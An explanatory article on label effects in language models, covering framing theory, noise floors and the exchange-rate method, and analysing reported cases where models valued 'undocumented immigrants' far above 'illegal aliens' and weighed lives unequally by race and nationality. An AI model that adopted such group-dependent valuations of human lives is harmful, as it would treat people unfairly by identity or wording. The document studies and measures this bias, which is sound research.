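# How AI models' judgments of a group change with the name used for it

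## Groups, their names, and how a model's judgment is measured

Most groups of people have more than one name, and a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) may judge a group differently depending on which name the question uses. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* summarizes tests by the writer Arctotherium in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the lives of "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable of any immigration category and those of "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable, although the two phrases refer to much the same people.

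A *label* is any word or phrase that refers to a group. Two labels *co-refer* when they pick out the same people.

### Reference and connotation

Philosophers of language separate what a word picks out from what it suggests. The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the example of "dog" and "cur", which refer to the same animals, though "cur" adds something like contempt. Frege called this addition "coloring" and held that it doesn't affect whether a sentence is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* explains that the same goes for names of peoples. On Frege's view, "Mary is English" and "Mary is a Limey" are true in exactly the same circumstances, though the second is rude. The more common word today is *connotation*, meaning the attitudes and associations a word carries beyond the people or thing it picks out.

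Philosophers disagree about where connotation comes from. Frege thought it existed in each hearer's mind. Michael Dummett objected that the meaning of a word is what speakers convey to one another, so it cannot be private. One way to meet this objection is to treat connotation as a disposition, so that "cur" has a negative connotation if hearing it tends to make competent speakers think of a mangy, dangerous dog. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, deny that a slur's offensiveness comes from its meaning at all. Their example is "mudblood", the slur in the Harry Potter books for wizards with non-magical parents, whose neutral counterpart is "muggle-born". A speaker can call someone a mudblood and add, without contradicting herself, that mudbloods are her favorite wizards. The word still offends, even though she has denied the bad opinion it supposedly expresses.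 Researchers measuring a model don't need to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that two words for the same people can get different reactions, which is what needs measuring.

An *endonym* is a group's own name for itself, such as "Deutsche". An *exonym* is a name that outsiders gave the group, such as the English "Germans" or the Polish "Niemcy" for the same people. A *slur* is a name that insults the group, such as "Limey". A *reclaimed slur* is one that the group has adopted for its own friendly or proud use, such as "queer".

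A *cue* is broader than a label and includes anything in a text that signals group membership, whether or not it names the group. The first name Tyrone is a cue because American readers associate it with Black men. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of cue: first names, dialect, the user's earlier conversations, and explicit statements, such as that the user is a Black male.

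### How a model comes to have judgments, and how researchers get at them

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict what comes next in vast amounts of writing, as Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes for AI assistants in general. In the process, it also learns the connotations of words. If writers mostly use "cur" near growling and mange, a model predicts their text better by giving growling and mange a higher probability after "cur". The same holds for the names of peoples. The model also has to learn from the text that two names refer to the same group, because nothing in the procedure tells it so outright.

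*Post-training* then shapes the predictor into an assistant, often using people's ratings of its answers. The model now writes the assistant's side of a dialogue, which Anthropic likens to simulating a character. If the model judges a group differently under two names, the difference can therefore come from what people wrote around each name or from which answers post-training rewarded.

Researchers have three usual ways of eliciting a judgment, and they do not measure quite the same thing.

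One is to read off word probabilities. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. A researcher can supply the opening "The English are" and then "The Limeys are", and compare how probable the word "rude" is after each. For a word w and two labels a and b, a convenient measure is

log P(w | text with a) − log P(w | text with b),

which is zero when the label makes no difference to that word. The method can pick up associations that a polite assistant would never state. But a high probability for "rude" after "Limeys" may only show that the model has a good idea of how people who write "Limeys" tend to go on. That is knowledge about speakers, and it need not be an opinion about the English.

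Ratings are a more direct measure, in which the researcher asks the model for a number or for a yes or no. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), models rated two language varieties, one of them Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that developed among young city people of many backgrounds. The researchers took the difference between the two ratings, with zero meaning no bias. On social class, six models had average gaps of between 40 and 52 points in the direction of the stereotype, while another had a gap of 10 points in the opposite direction. Tonneau and colleagues asked models what starting salary a user should request and whether a user with certain symptoms should see a doctor, and accepted only a dollar figure or one word in reply. Short answers are easy to compare, but they leave out tone and explanation, where a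 model might treat people differently even when it recommends the same thing.

In a forced choice, the model has to pick between two options, such as saving some number of people in one group from a terminal illness or some number in another. A researcher can use many such choices to estimate an *exchange rate*, the number of members of one group that the model treats as worth one member of the other. Arctotherium's figures are exchange rates of this kind. Forced choices reveal preferences that a model would decline to state, but they can also make a slight preference look strong, because a model that consistently leans a little toward one group will choose that group every time.

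### Label effects and group effects

Let J(q, a) stand for a model's judgment on question q when the group appears under label a. The model has *label invariance* if, for any co-referring labels a and b,

J(q, a) = J(q, b), up to noise.

A model's answers can vary from run to run, so J is best read as an average over several runs or, for a yes-or-no question, as the share of runs in which the model answers yes. The definition does not settle whether a model should be invariant, because that depends on what the change of name conveys.

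The *label effect* is the change in the judgment when the label changes and the group stays the same. The *group effect* is the change when the group changes and the kind of label or cue stays the same. The table below shows the difference between the two effects, using invented trustworthiness ratings from 0 to 100 for two groups that each have an endonym and an exonym.

| Invented ratings | Endonym | Exonym |
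|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 72 | 58 |
| Group 2 | 70 | 61 |

Comparing scores across each row gives the label effects. Switching from endonym to exonym lowers Group 1's score by 14 points (58 − 72 = −14) and Group 2's by 9 (61 − 70 = −9). Comparing scores down each column gives the group effects. Group 1 scores 2 points higher than Group 2 under endonyms (72 − 70) and 3 points lower under exonyms (58 − 61). A tester who used only endonyms would therefore report a slight bias in favor of Group 1, while one who used only exonyms would report a slight bias against it. Both would have calculated correctly, but they would have missed that changing the name affects the score several times more than changing the group.

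Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, with cues that the user was Black or White, male or female. Neither race nor gender should have affected the right answer. For each request, they measured how far a cue shifted the answer from the one the model gave without a cue, then correlated these shifts across requests. The correlation was about 0.98 between different racial groups signaled by the same kind of cue, but only about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group.

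That comparison relies on correlation, which is unaffected by a constant gap. If a model had cut every salary for one group by $5,000, the two sets of movements would still have correlated perfectly. The researchers therefore also compared average outcomes for Black and White users directly, and the results supported the same conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, there was at least one pair of cues for which the model clearly favored one race under one cue and the other race under the other. In 32% of cases, an audit using a single cue would have found a different direction of racial bias from the one found with the majority of cues. Part of the difference between cues may have nothing to do with groups, because a dialect or an earlier conversation, unlike a label, changes the vocabulary and length of a request along with the apparent identity of the user.

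Changing only a name makes it possible to measure the name's effect. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) had models make predictions from data fields that correlate with group membership, and changed the fields' names but not their values. When the models had no worked examples to learn from, they relied less on the fields when these had social names than when they had the names of biomarkers (biological measurements). The difference was 20.7 points for the Claude model Sonnet and 6.6 points for DeepSeek, with GPT and Qwen in between. Accuracy did not fall. The study renamed data fields rather than groups of people, but it shows that a name alone can substantially change how much a model relies on the same data.

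Invariance must also hold on each question separately, and an average can hide failures. If switching to the exonym lowers a group's rating by 14 points on one question and raises it by 14 on another, the average label effect is zero, but the model is not label-invariant on either question. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) found that averages hid similar failures when the wording of questions changed more generally. They gave nine models many versions of each legal, medical and financial case, some with a negation and some with a premise that nudged toward a wrong answer. On yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was between 52% and 61%, yet no model answered every version of even one case correctly.

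The zero is less serious than it sounds, because each case had more than fifty versions and the models were doing little better than a coin toss. The multiple-choice results are more informative. Average accuracy was 48% to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, and the models got every version right in 1.4% to 35.2% of cases.

### The noise floor

A model's answers vary a little across reruns and neutral rewordings of the same prompt. The *noise floor* is the amount of this variation, and a label effect is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds the noise floor.

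Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, show a good way to make the comparison, though they studied the wording of risks rather than the names of groups. They described decisions such as whether to start a medical treatment, and stated the same odds either as a gain (a 60% chance that it will lead to a good outcome) or as a loss (a 40% chance that it will not). The model had to recommend yes, no or uncertain.

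To measure how often answers differ even when the wording stays the same, the researchers took 32 scenarios at four levels of probability and gave each wording to three models three times. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, to zero. Reruns of the same wording still disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons, while gain and loss wordings disagreed in 34.32%. The difference in wording could therefore explain roughly 27 percentage points of the disagreement, rather than all 34.

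The size of a measured effect also depends on what counts as a different answer. In the main experiment, with seven models and 240 scenarios, the recommendation changed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". A test of group labels that allowed only yes or no might miss most of an effect like this one.

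The floor is also the target for any remedy. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts to state both probabilities, disagreement between the gain and loss versions fell to 6.68%, about as low as expected from the reruns. Telling the models to disregard the phrasing reduced it only to 22.83%.

Reruns capture only part of the noise floor, because a new label is also a new string of words, and a model may react to any new string. Kim and colleagues' data give some idea of the size of this effect. Some of their multiple-choice items named the correct option in three interchangeable ways ("Is this A?", "This is A, correct?" and "This is A, right?"). For all nine models, the share of items answered correctly under all three phrasings was about 3 to 9 percentage points below the average for a single phrasing, so at least that share of items got inconsistent answers to equivalent questions.

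Suppose that a group's average rating typically moves by 4 points when a researcher rewords the questions neutrally and reruns them. In the invented ratings above, the label effects of 14 and 9 points are well above that floor. The group effects of 2 and 3 points are below it, so the apparent reversal of bias between endonyms and exonyms could be noise.

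## When a change of name should change the judgment

A label effect that exceeds the noise floor is real, but that doesn't make it a mistake. The case for calling it one rests on a short argument:

1. The two labels pick out the same people.
2. The question is about those people.
3. What is true of those people, or owed to them, does not depend on what anyone calls them.
4. So the answer should be the same under either label.

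Suppose a bank asks a model whether Luis, an American whose parents came from Mexico, can afford a mortgage. His income and debts are the same whether his file calls him Hispanic or Latino. A model that approves him under one word and rejects him under the other has made at least one mistake.

The argument applies an old rule of logic to people. If two names stand for the same thing, whatever is true of it under one name is true of it under the other. Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too. *Frege's Problem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the rule as a step from t₁ = t₂ and φ(t₁) to φ(t₂), where φ is the rest of the sentence. Frege noticed in 1892 that the rule seems to fail in some sentences, which is the problem the title refers to.

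Decision theory has a similar principle for choices, which Tversky and Kahneman call invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). It holds that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They thought it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it, but people violate it. In one experiment, some respondents read that 90 of 100 lung cancer patients live through surgery and all 100 live through radiation therapy. Others read that 10 of 100 die from surgery and none from radiation. The longer-term figures were also equivalent in the two versions. Of those who read about survival, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

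The logical rule applies to what is true and the principle of invariance to what one should choose, so together they cover both halves of the third premise. But Tversky and Kahneman require two descriptions to lead to the same choice only if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them as the same problem. A physician who compared the two sets of cancer figures would agree that they match, but it is less clear that everyone would say the same of "Hispanic" and "Latino".

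### Labels that only overlap

According to LX's *Confused About When to Use Hispanic, Latino or Latinx?*, "Hispanic" classifies people by language and "Latino" by location, so a Brazilian is Latino but not Hispanic, and a Spaniard is Hispanic but not Latino. The US government instead uses "Hispanic or Latino" as a single category for people of Spanish culture or origin, which leaves out Brazilians, as Pew Research Center's *Who is Hispanic?* explains. The two words therefore refer to the same group on a federal form, but to different, though overlapping, groups under LX's definitions.

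Many Brazilians in the United States call themselves Hispanic or Latino, although the official definition excludes them. When people tell the Census Bureau that they are Hispanic or Latino and give their origin as Brazilian, the bureau normally reclassifies them as neither. In 2020 a processing error left at least 416,000 of them in the category, more than two-thirds of all Brazilians in the country, compared with 14,000 the year before. The bureau's reclassification, more than the immigrants' own answers, probably explains why Lopez, Krogstad and Passel reported in an earlier Pew analysis that only about 3% of immigrants from Brazil called themselves Hispanic in 2018. The data don't show whether Brazilians accept "Hispanic", "Latino" or both, because the bureau's question offers the two words together.

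Brazilians are too few to explain a large gap between a model's ratings of "Hispanics" and "Latinos". If 416,000 was more than two-thirds of them, there were fewer than 624,000 in total, compared with 62.1 million Hispanics. Adding every Brazilian to the group would make them about 1% of it. Even if a model rated Brazilians 100 points below everyone else on a 100-point scale, the group's average would fall by only about 1 point, so they couldn't account for a 10-point gap.

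Even when two groups overlap, a person may belong to only one of them. A Brazilian student might qualify for a scholarship for Latino students but not for one for Hispanic students, and a model should give different answers about the two. Mandel (2022) argues in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* that if two descriptions in a framing experiment are not equivalent, different responses to them don't show whether people are rational. Anyone testing a model therefore has to establish that two labels refer to the same people before calling a difference in its answers an error.

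Two names can also refer to the same people by coincidence. Suppose that everyone in a village belongs to its church, and that the church has no other members. "The villagers" and "the congregation" then refer to the same people, so their average age is the same under either name. But if half of them left the church tomorrow, the congregation would shrink while the village stayed the same size. Answers to questions about what could happen therefore need to match only if both names refer to the same people in the imagined situation as well as the actual one.

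### Questions about words and beliefs

The second premise fails when the question is about a word, a speaker or somebody's beliefs. "Istanbul" has eight letters and "Constantinople" has fourteen, although the city is the same. LibreTexts' *Propositional attitudes* gives the example that "Samuel Clemens adopted the pen name Mark Twain" is true, while "Mark Twain adopted the pen name Samuel Clemens" is false. The Census Bureau added the word "Latino" to its question in 2000, and a model that gave the same date for "Hispanic" would be wrong, even if the two words referred to exactly the same people.

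Reports of belief are harder. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong. She doesn't know that Superman is her colleague Clark Kent, so it seems false that she believes Clark Kent is strong. Some philosophers dispute this. *A Millian Heir Rejects the Wages of Sinn* (1990) defends the view that a name contributes only the person it stands for to a sentence's content. On that view, Lois does believe that Clark Kent is strong, odd as that sounds. The paper argues that the apparent change in truth when the names are swapped is no evidence against the view, because swapping plain synonyms seems to have a similar effect.

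A model that summarizes an opinion poll should keep the name the poll used for a group. If respondents gave their opinion of "Latinos", a summary that reports their opinion of "Hispanics" may mislead readers, because respondents might have answered differently if the poll had used that name.

### What a model can learn from the choice of word

Even when two labels refer to the same people and the question is about those people, the choice of label can be informative. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* (2022), argue that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision only if neither "leaks" relevant information that the other doesn't. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, similarly argues that a frame can be implicit testimony. If a colleague says that an applicant got 60% of a test right, rather than 40% wrong, she may be hinting that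 the applicant is worth hiring. That gives the listener evidence beyond the score, which is the same either way. The third premise still holds, because the truth about the applicant doesn't depend on the colleague's wording.

A group's name can be a clue to where and when someone is writing. "Hispanic" is more common in the eastern United States, according to The Diversity Style Guide. An undated census form that asks whether a person is "Latino" can't be older than 2000.

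Users also mention their own group, sometimes because it affects what they need to know. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a test for this in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. A language model judges whether deleting each mention of identity in a question would change the information needed for the answer. If not, the system removes the mention before answering. Across 18 identities, from "PhD" to "senior citizen", this reduced differences in answer quality by an average of 77% compared with ordinary prompting.

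Deleting a group's name from a prompt shows whether the group matters to the answer, but not whether the choice of name should. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men and not to women. If a user asks whether he could be drafted and mentions that he is a man, the system should take that into account, and it should give the same answer if he writes "male" instead. Checking both requires swapping the labels as well as deleting them.

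A model can therefore be label-invariant and still judge groups very differently, and a developer who confuses label invariance with treating all groups alike could do harm. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire when groups should get different answers. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that forcing models to treat groups identically can cause serious factual errors. It proposes that models can recognize relevant differences but fail on such questions because they answer an easier question about fairness instead.

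### Can a framing effect be rational?

All of these objections rest on a difference between the two cases other than the name. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that a person can rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both describe the same outcome.

One of his examples is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who can either kill King Duncan and take his throne or let him live. Macbeth prefers bravely taking the throne to backing away from his resolution. He also prefers fulfilling his duty to Duncan to murdering the king. If o is killing Duncan, a is sparing him, and F₁ and F₂ are the two ways of describing the killing, then

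F₁(o) ≻ a and a ≻ F₂(o),

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*. His main reason for thinking that they can be rational is that some considerations have force only within a frame. Macbeth's ambition moves him when he thinks of the throne and loses its hold when he thinks of murder, so no neutral description would do justice to both. Bermúdez does set limits, which Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, quotes. The frames must not contradict each other or rest on false beliefs.

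*Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (Fisher, 2022) objects that people in Bermúdez's examples, such as Macbeth, know that both descriptions fit one outcome, and that this undermines the claim that their preferences concern only the outcome as described. Dohrn accepts that reasons and desires can depend on the frame, but denies that preferences therefore do. He thinks a preference is what guides a deliberate choice like Macbeth's between killing Duncan and sparing him. Macbeth's later remorse could come from a conflicting desire or a change of mind rather than a second preference that he had all along.

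Dohrn's reply is more persuasive when a model has to approve or reject a loan. The considerations that bear on whether Luis can repay it are the same whether he is called "Hispanic" or "Latino". "Murder" and "taking the throne" at least draw attention to different features of what Macbeth is about to do, but the two words for Luis don't draw attention to different features of his finances.

Sher and McKenzie offer a more modest defense of framing effects. The principle of invariance assumes that a person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the person either prefers one or values both equally. Real preferences are often vaguer. Someone may think a mug is worth between $5 and $10 without having an exact price in mind. If the wording then tips the choice between two options the person hasn't ranked, the wording does no harm.

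Suppose any starting salary from $70,000 to $75,000 would be a sensible request for a certain job. A model that suggests $75,000 to users who call themselves Hispanic and $70,000 to those who call themselves Latino has given nobody bad advice. But this reasoning applies only to a single choice, and Sher and McKenzie note that repeated choices raise subtler issues. A model may answer the same question for thousands of people. If it always suggests the lower salary to users who call themselves Latino, they will ask for $5,000 less than users who call themselves Hispanic because of the word they used.

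### Four tasks with the same two names

The effect of swapping "Hispanic" and "Latino" should depend on the task, even when the disagreement about Brazil and Spain doesn't matter because both words refer to Luis or people like him.

The decision on Luis's loan should not change with the name used for his group. It should depend on whether he can repay the money, and both words refer to the same man. His group shouldn't affect the decision, so the group's name shouldn't either. Even if "Hispanic" suggests that he lives in the East, that doesn't justify a different answer, because the bank already has his address.

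Whether a post is hostile can depend on its wording, so the name it uses for a group could matter. Changing "Hispanics" to "Latinos" usually shouldn't affect the judgment. "Hispanics are ruining this town" is hostile, and so is the same sentence about Latinos, so a moderation system that removed one and kept the other would be making a mistake. A different pair of names could justify different judgments. "My new neighbors are English" is harmless, but "My new neighbors are Limeys" may well be an insult.

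When a model guesses who wrote a text, its guess should depend on the name the text uses for a group, because word choice is evidence about the author. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of writers in the East say "Hispanic" and 40% say "Latino", while 45% of writers in the West say "Hispanic" and 55% say "Latino". If the text is equally likely to come from either region, the probability that its author is Eastern is 60/(60 + 45), or 57%, if it says "Hispanic" and 40/(40 + 55), or 42%, if it says "Latino". The name should therefore change the model's estimate by about 15 points. A model that answered 50% for both names would be ignoring this evidence, while answers of 90% for "Hispanic" and 10% for "Latino" would reflect a stereotype.

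Guessing the author's ethnicity from the word used is harder. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Hispanic adults preferred "Hispanic" and 30% preferred "Latino", but the guess also depends on how often everyone else uses each word.

The label used for a group should affect the wording of a model's reply but not its substance. If Luis calls himself Latino, it is polite for the model to do the same, though it shouldn't copy slurs that users write. If he gives no hint, neither "Latino" nor "Hispanic" will suit everyone. According to Pew, more than half of Hispanic adults most often describe themselves by their family's country of origin, as in "Mexican" or "Mexican American". Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed their system to separate wording from substance. It first writes an answer without the irrelevant identity, and can then adapt the tone or level of explanation. If a check finds that the meaning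 has changed, the system returns the original answer.

### A rule, and where it is weakest

These cases support the rule that a model should give the same answer under two labels when both refer to the same people and the question is about those people. A tester can swap the labels and check whether they still refer to the same people, and whether someone who knew everything about those people could answer without seeing the wording. If the answer to both is yes, any difference beyond the noise floor is an error. Otherwise, the model's answer may change, but only as much as the difference in reference, wording or evidence justifies.

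This rule is hardest to apply when a label is evidence about the people it names. In surveys from 2015 and 2016, Pew asked Americans with Hispanic ancestry whether they considered themselves Hispanic. Among those with US-born parents and at least one immigrant grandparent, 77% did, compared with 50% of those whose grandparents were all born in the United States.

Suppose that Daniel has Mexican ancestors and is equally likely to belong to either of these generations. If he calls himself Hispanic, the probability that he has an immigrant grandparent is 77/(77 + 50), or 61%. If he calls himself an American of Mexican descent and says that he isn't Hispanic, the probability is 23/(23 + 50), or 32%. Both descriptions fit Daniel, at least if ancestry is what makes someone Hispanic, and the question is about his family, so the answer should be the same under the rule, even though ordinary reasoning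 about evidence gives answers 29 points apart.

A defender of the rule can answer that more than a name has changed, because what Daniel calls himself is a fact about him and the two versions of the question therefore describe him differently. If a clerk had picked the word, it would be evidence about the clerk. This answer is good in principle, but a model that reads "Daniel is Hispanic" often can't tell who chose the word. In a loan decision, the bank can still require the same judgment for both names, because it shouldn't use evidence about Daniel's ancestry at all. On a question of fact, this requirement will sometimes make the model less accurate. A tester can avoid the problem by stating in the prompt who chose the label, for instance that the bank assigned it at random from two terms on its form.

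## Politically loaded names: "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens"

Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (2025) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" very differently. The method comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025), which tests whether a language model's choices in separate conversations are consistent enough to count as values. How much the figures mean depends on how that method converts single choices into exchange rates between people.

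### From choices to exchange rates

The researchers first write outcomes as short sentences, such as "You receive $5,000." To compare groups, they write sentences about saving different numbers of people from a terminal illness, for example 10 people from Japan or 100 from Italy.

They then show the model two outcomes at a time and require it to choose one. The order of the options can affect the answer, so they ask about each pair in both orders and calculate how often the model chose each outcome. Comparing every pair would take many queries, so a program picks the pairs likely to be most informative.

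The next step is to fit a *Thurstonian model*, which gives each outcome a *utility*, a number for how desirable the choices make it look. The utility varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns a distance along the standard bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have means 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the language model should choose the better one in Φ(1), or 84%, of cases. In practice the calculation runs backward. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the choices the language model actually made.

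Finally, the researchers fit a curve for each group X, with N standing for the number of people:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

Here b is the utility of saving one person in the group, and a measures how much the utility grows with the number saved. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two groups have the same utility. If both curves have the same slope a, then N people in group X are worth M people in group Y when

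M/N = e^((b_X − b_Y)/a).

The exchange rate depends as much on the slope as on the gap between the groups. If one label has a utility 1.2 higher than another, the exchange rate is e^2.4, or about 11, with a slope of 0.5, but only e^1.2, or about 3.3, with a slope of 1. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong reaction to a name or from a weak reaction to the number of people, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

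If the slope is zero or negative, the rate is meaningless. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which fits utilities of the same kind, checks that saving more people of the same religion or country gets a higher utility. When Arctotherium used deaths as the outcomes, the small model GPT-5 Nano preferred more Chinese deaths to fewer, so China had no exchange rate and couldn't go on the chart.

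Mazeika and colleagues found that a single utility scale fits the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They concluded that language models have coherent but unattractive value systems. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life.

### The label effect in three models

In October 2025 Arctotherium ran the experiment on newer models and added immigration labels, including "undocumented immigrants", "illegal aliens", "legal immigrants", "skilled immigrants", "native-born Americans" and "ICE agents" (who work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports people). The outcomes involved saving people from terminal illness, because questions about deaths produced too many unusable answers.

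The post doesn't state the ratio between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", but readers can calculate it from other ratios in the post. Because exchange rates are ratios, the effect of changing the name is a factor rather than a difference.

For GPT-5, one legal immigrant was worth about 33 ICE agents, and one illegal alien about 3. All the immigrant labels other than "illegal aliens" had roughly equal values, so an undocumented immigrant was also worth about 33 ICE agents, or about 11 times as much as an illegal alien.

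For Claude Haiku 4.5, one undocumented immigrant was worth between 40 and about 70 illegal aliens. The upper limit follows from comparisons with ICE agents: an undocumented immigrant was worth about 7,000 of them and an illegal alien more than 100. The lower limit follows from a comparison with native-born Americans. An undocumented immigrant was worth more than 40 of them, and each was worth more than an illegal alien, because only ICE agents ranked below illegal aliens.

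Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, ranked the labels in much the same order as Haiku but valued an undocumented immigrant only 30% more than an ICE agent. If it ranked illegal aliens between the two, as Haiku did, it valued an undocumented immigrant at most 1.3 times as much as an illegal alien.

| Model | One undocumented immigrant, in ICE agents | One illegal alien, in ICE agents | Label effect |
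|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 33 | about 3 | about 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 7,000 | between 100 and 175 | 40 to 70 |
| Grok 4 Fast | about 1.3 | between 1 and 1.3 | 1 to 1.3 |

The label also reverses the direction of GPT-5's apparent bias. GPT-5 valued immigrants at two to three times as much as native-born Americans, which makes one native-born American worth 11 to 16 ICE agents. It therefore valued someone living in the country without permission at two or three native-born Americans when the label was "undocumented immigrant", but at only about a fifth to a quarter of one when it was "illegal alien".

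These results come from one blogger, Arctotherium, who paid for the tests himself and ran the models without letting them reason first. Testing GPT-5 on eleven countries cost about $20, and would have cost about 100 times as much with reasoning. He doesn't report how much of the difference between the immigration labels could be noise, and his race results suggest that the choice of measure matters a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued white people far below every other race when the outcome was saving people from terminal illness, but about half as much as the others when it was extra years of healthy life. When the outcome was deaths, the model ranked white people above Middle Easterners, although many of those answers were unusable. The factor of 11 could easily be 5 or 20 on another measure. The difference seems less likely to disappear, because Kimi K2, a Chinese model, showed nearly the same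 pattern as GPT-5.

### Do the two names pick out the same people?

A model asked about saving people from an illness should give the same answer for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" if both names refer to the same people. The two names don't match exactly in American law. The Immigration and Nationality Act defines an alien as anyone who is not a citizen or national of the United States, but it doesn't count tourists, foreign students and other temporary visitors as immigrants. A tourist whose visa ran out last week might therefore be an illegal alien but not an immigrant.

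In ordinary usage, the two names don't always cover the same people. Since 2012, a federal program called DACA has let some people who arrived as children stay and work for renewable periods, without giving them lawful status. Newspapers often call DACA recipients undocumented, but some people who would call a recent border crosser an "illegal alien" might hesitate to use that name for a DACA recipient.

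Differences like these in who the two terms cover are too small to explain the figures. If nine in ten undocumented immigrants were also illegal aliens, and GPT-5 valued each of those nine at 1 unit, it would have to value the tenth at 101 units for undocumented immigrants to average 11 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 101 = 11). Nothing about DACA recipients would justify valuing one of them as much as a hundred border crossers.

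A bigger difficulty is that both phrases were in the same pool of labels, so the program could ask whether the model would rather save some number of undocumented immigrants or some number of illegal aliens. A person would probably assume that the question referred to two different groups, because otherwise the choice makes little sense. The model's answers might reflect the same reading, perhaps with "illegal aliens" taken to mean people with criminal records. A cleaner test would use only one of the two phrases in each run and compare it with the same reference group, such as native-born Americans. If the factor of 11 remained, a direct choice between the two phrases could not explain it.

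The comparison also changes two words at once, replacing "undocumented" with "illegal" and "immigrants" with "aliens". Adding "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented aliens" to the list would separate the effects of the two changes. If "illegal immigrants" scored close to "undocumented immigrants", most of the effect would come from "aliens", a word that many readers associate with extraterrestrials.

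### A value on people or a reaction to words

One reader of the results argued that if a model gives the same people very different values under two names, the numbers can't be a coherent value that it places on those people. The reader thought it more likely that the model had learned the *valence* of each phrase, meaning how positive or negative its connotation is, from its training text and post-training examples.

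The first half of this argument is sound, at least to the extent that the labels co-refer. The second half goes further than one pair of labels can. Suppose that a model's valuation has two parts, one for the people and one for the name:

ln(value) = v(people) + c(label).

For GPT-5, the difference between c for "undocumented immigrants" and c for "illegal aliens" is ln 11, or about 2.4. Both names refer to the same people, so v cancels out of the comparison and could be zero or very large. The result shows that names have a considerable effect on GPT-5's choices, but not that they are the only influence.

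To estimate v, a tester would need several groups that can each appear under both names. For example, the tester could ask about undocumented immigrants from Ireland and Mexico, and then about illegal aliens from the same two countries. If the model valued the Irish twice as much as the Mexicans under both names, its preference would seem to be about where people come from. If it favored the Irish under one name and the Mexicans under the other, there would be little reason to say that it places a value on either group.

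The models' disagreements are hard to explain with the simplest version of the valence theory. GPT-5 Nano valued native-born Americans 18 times as much as undocumented immigrants, while Haiku valued undocumented immigrants more than 40 times as much as native-born Americans. Large models learn from much the same public writing, so if valence came straight from that writing, one would expect them to agree on which of these phrases sounds better. Post-training could account for the difference, but a theory that can attribute any result to post-training predicts little. A fair test would measure each phrase's valence in a model independently of its exchange rates, for instance from the probabilities of the words that follow the phrase, and then check whether valence predicts those rates.

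The reader did make some predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- The gap between mothers and fathers will be much smaller than the gap between women and men.
- Models will value people with brown eyes and people with blue eyes about equally.
- They will value an "American with German ancestry" far above a "White" person.
- They will prefer a "guy" or a "dude" to a "man".
- With one exception that is harder to call, they will prefer a neutral ethnic name to a slur for the same people.

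The prediction about eye color is the most useful. Most of the models that Arctotherium tested valued white people well below others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued them one-eighth as much as Black people. Blue eyes are found mostly among people of European descent, so the low value should carry over at least in part to people with blue eyes if it is attached to the people, but not if it is attached to the word "white".

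The German prediction is less clear-cut, because Americans with German ancestry are only some of the white population, and the phrase adds a nationality. In GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country, Germans came third from last and Americans last. A model with that ranking might give an "American with German ancestry" a low value for reasons unrelated to race.

Nobody appears to have tested these predictions. Later experiments have mostly added new groups. Pirate Wires' *New Data Reveals Political Bias in LLMs* reports that in Arctotherium's follow-up on political affiliation, most models valued environmentalists and socialists above capitalists. Those names refer to different people, so the result can't separate v from c. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that developed the method, has published exchange rates for 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, covering people, companies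 and countries. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the two immigration phrases on a 2026 model.

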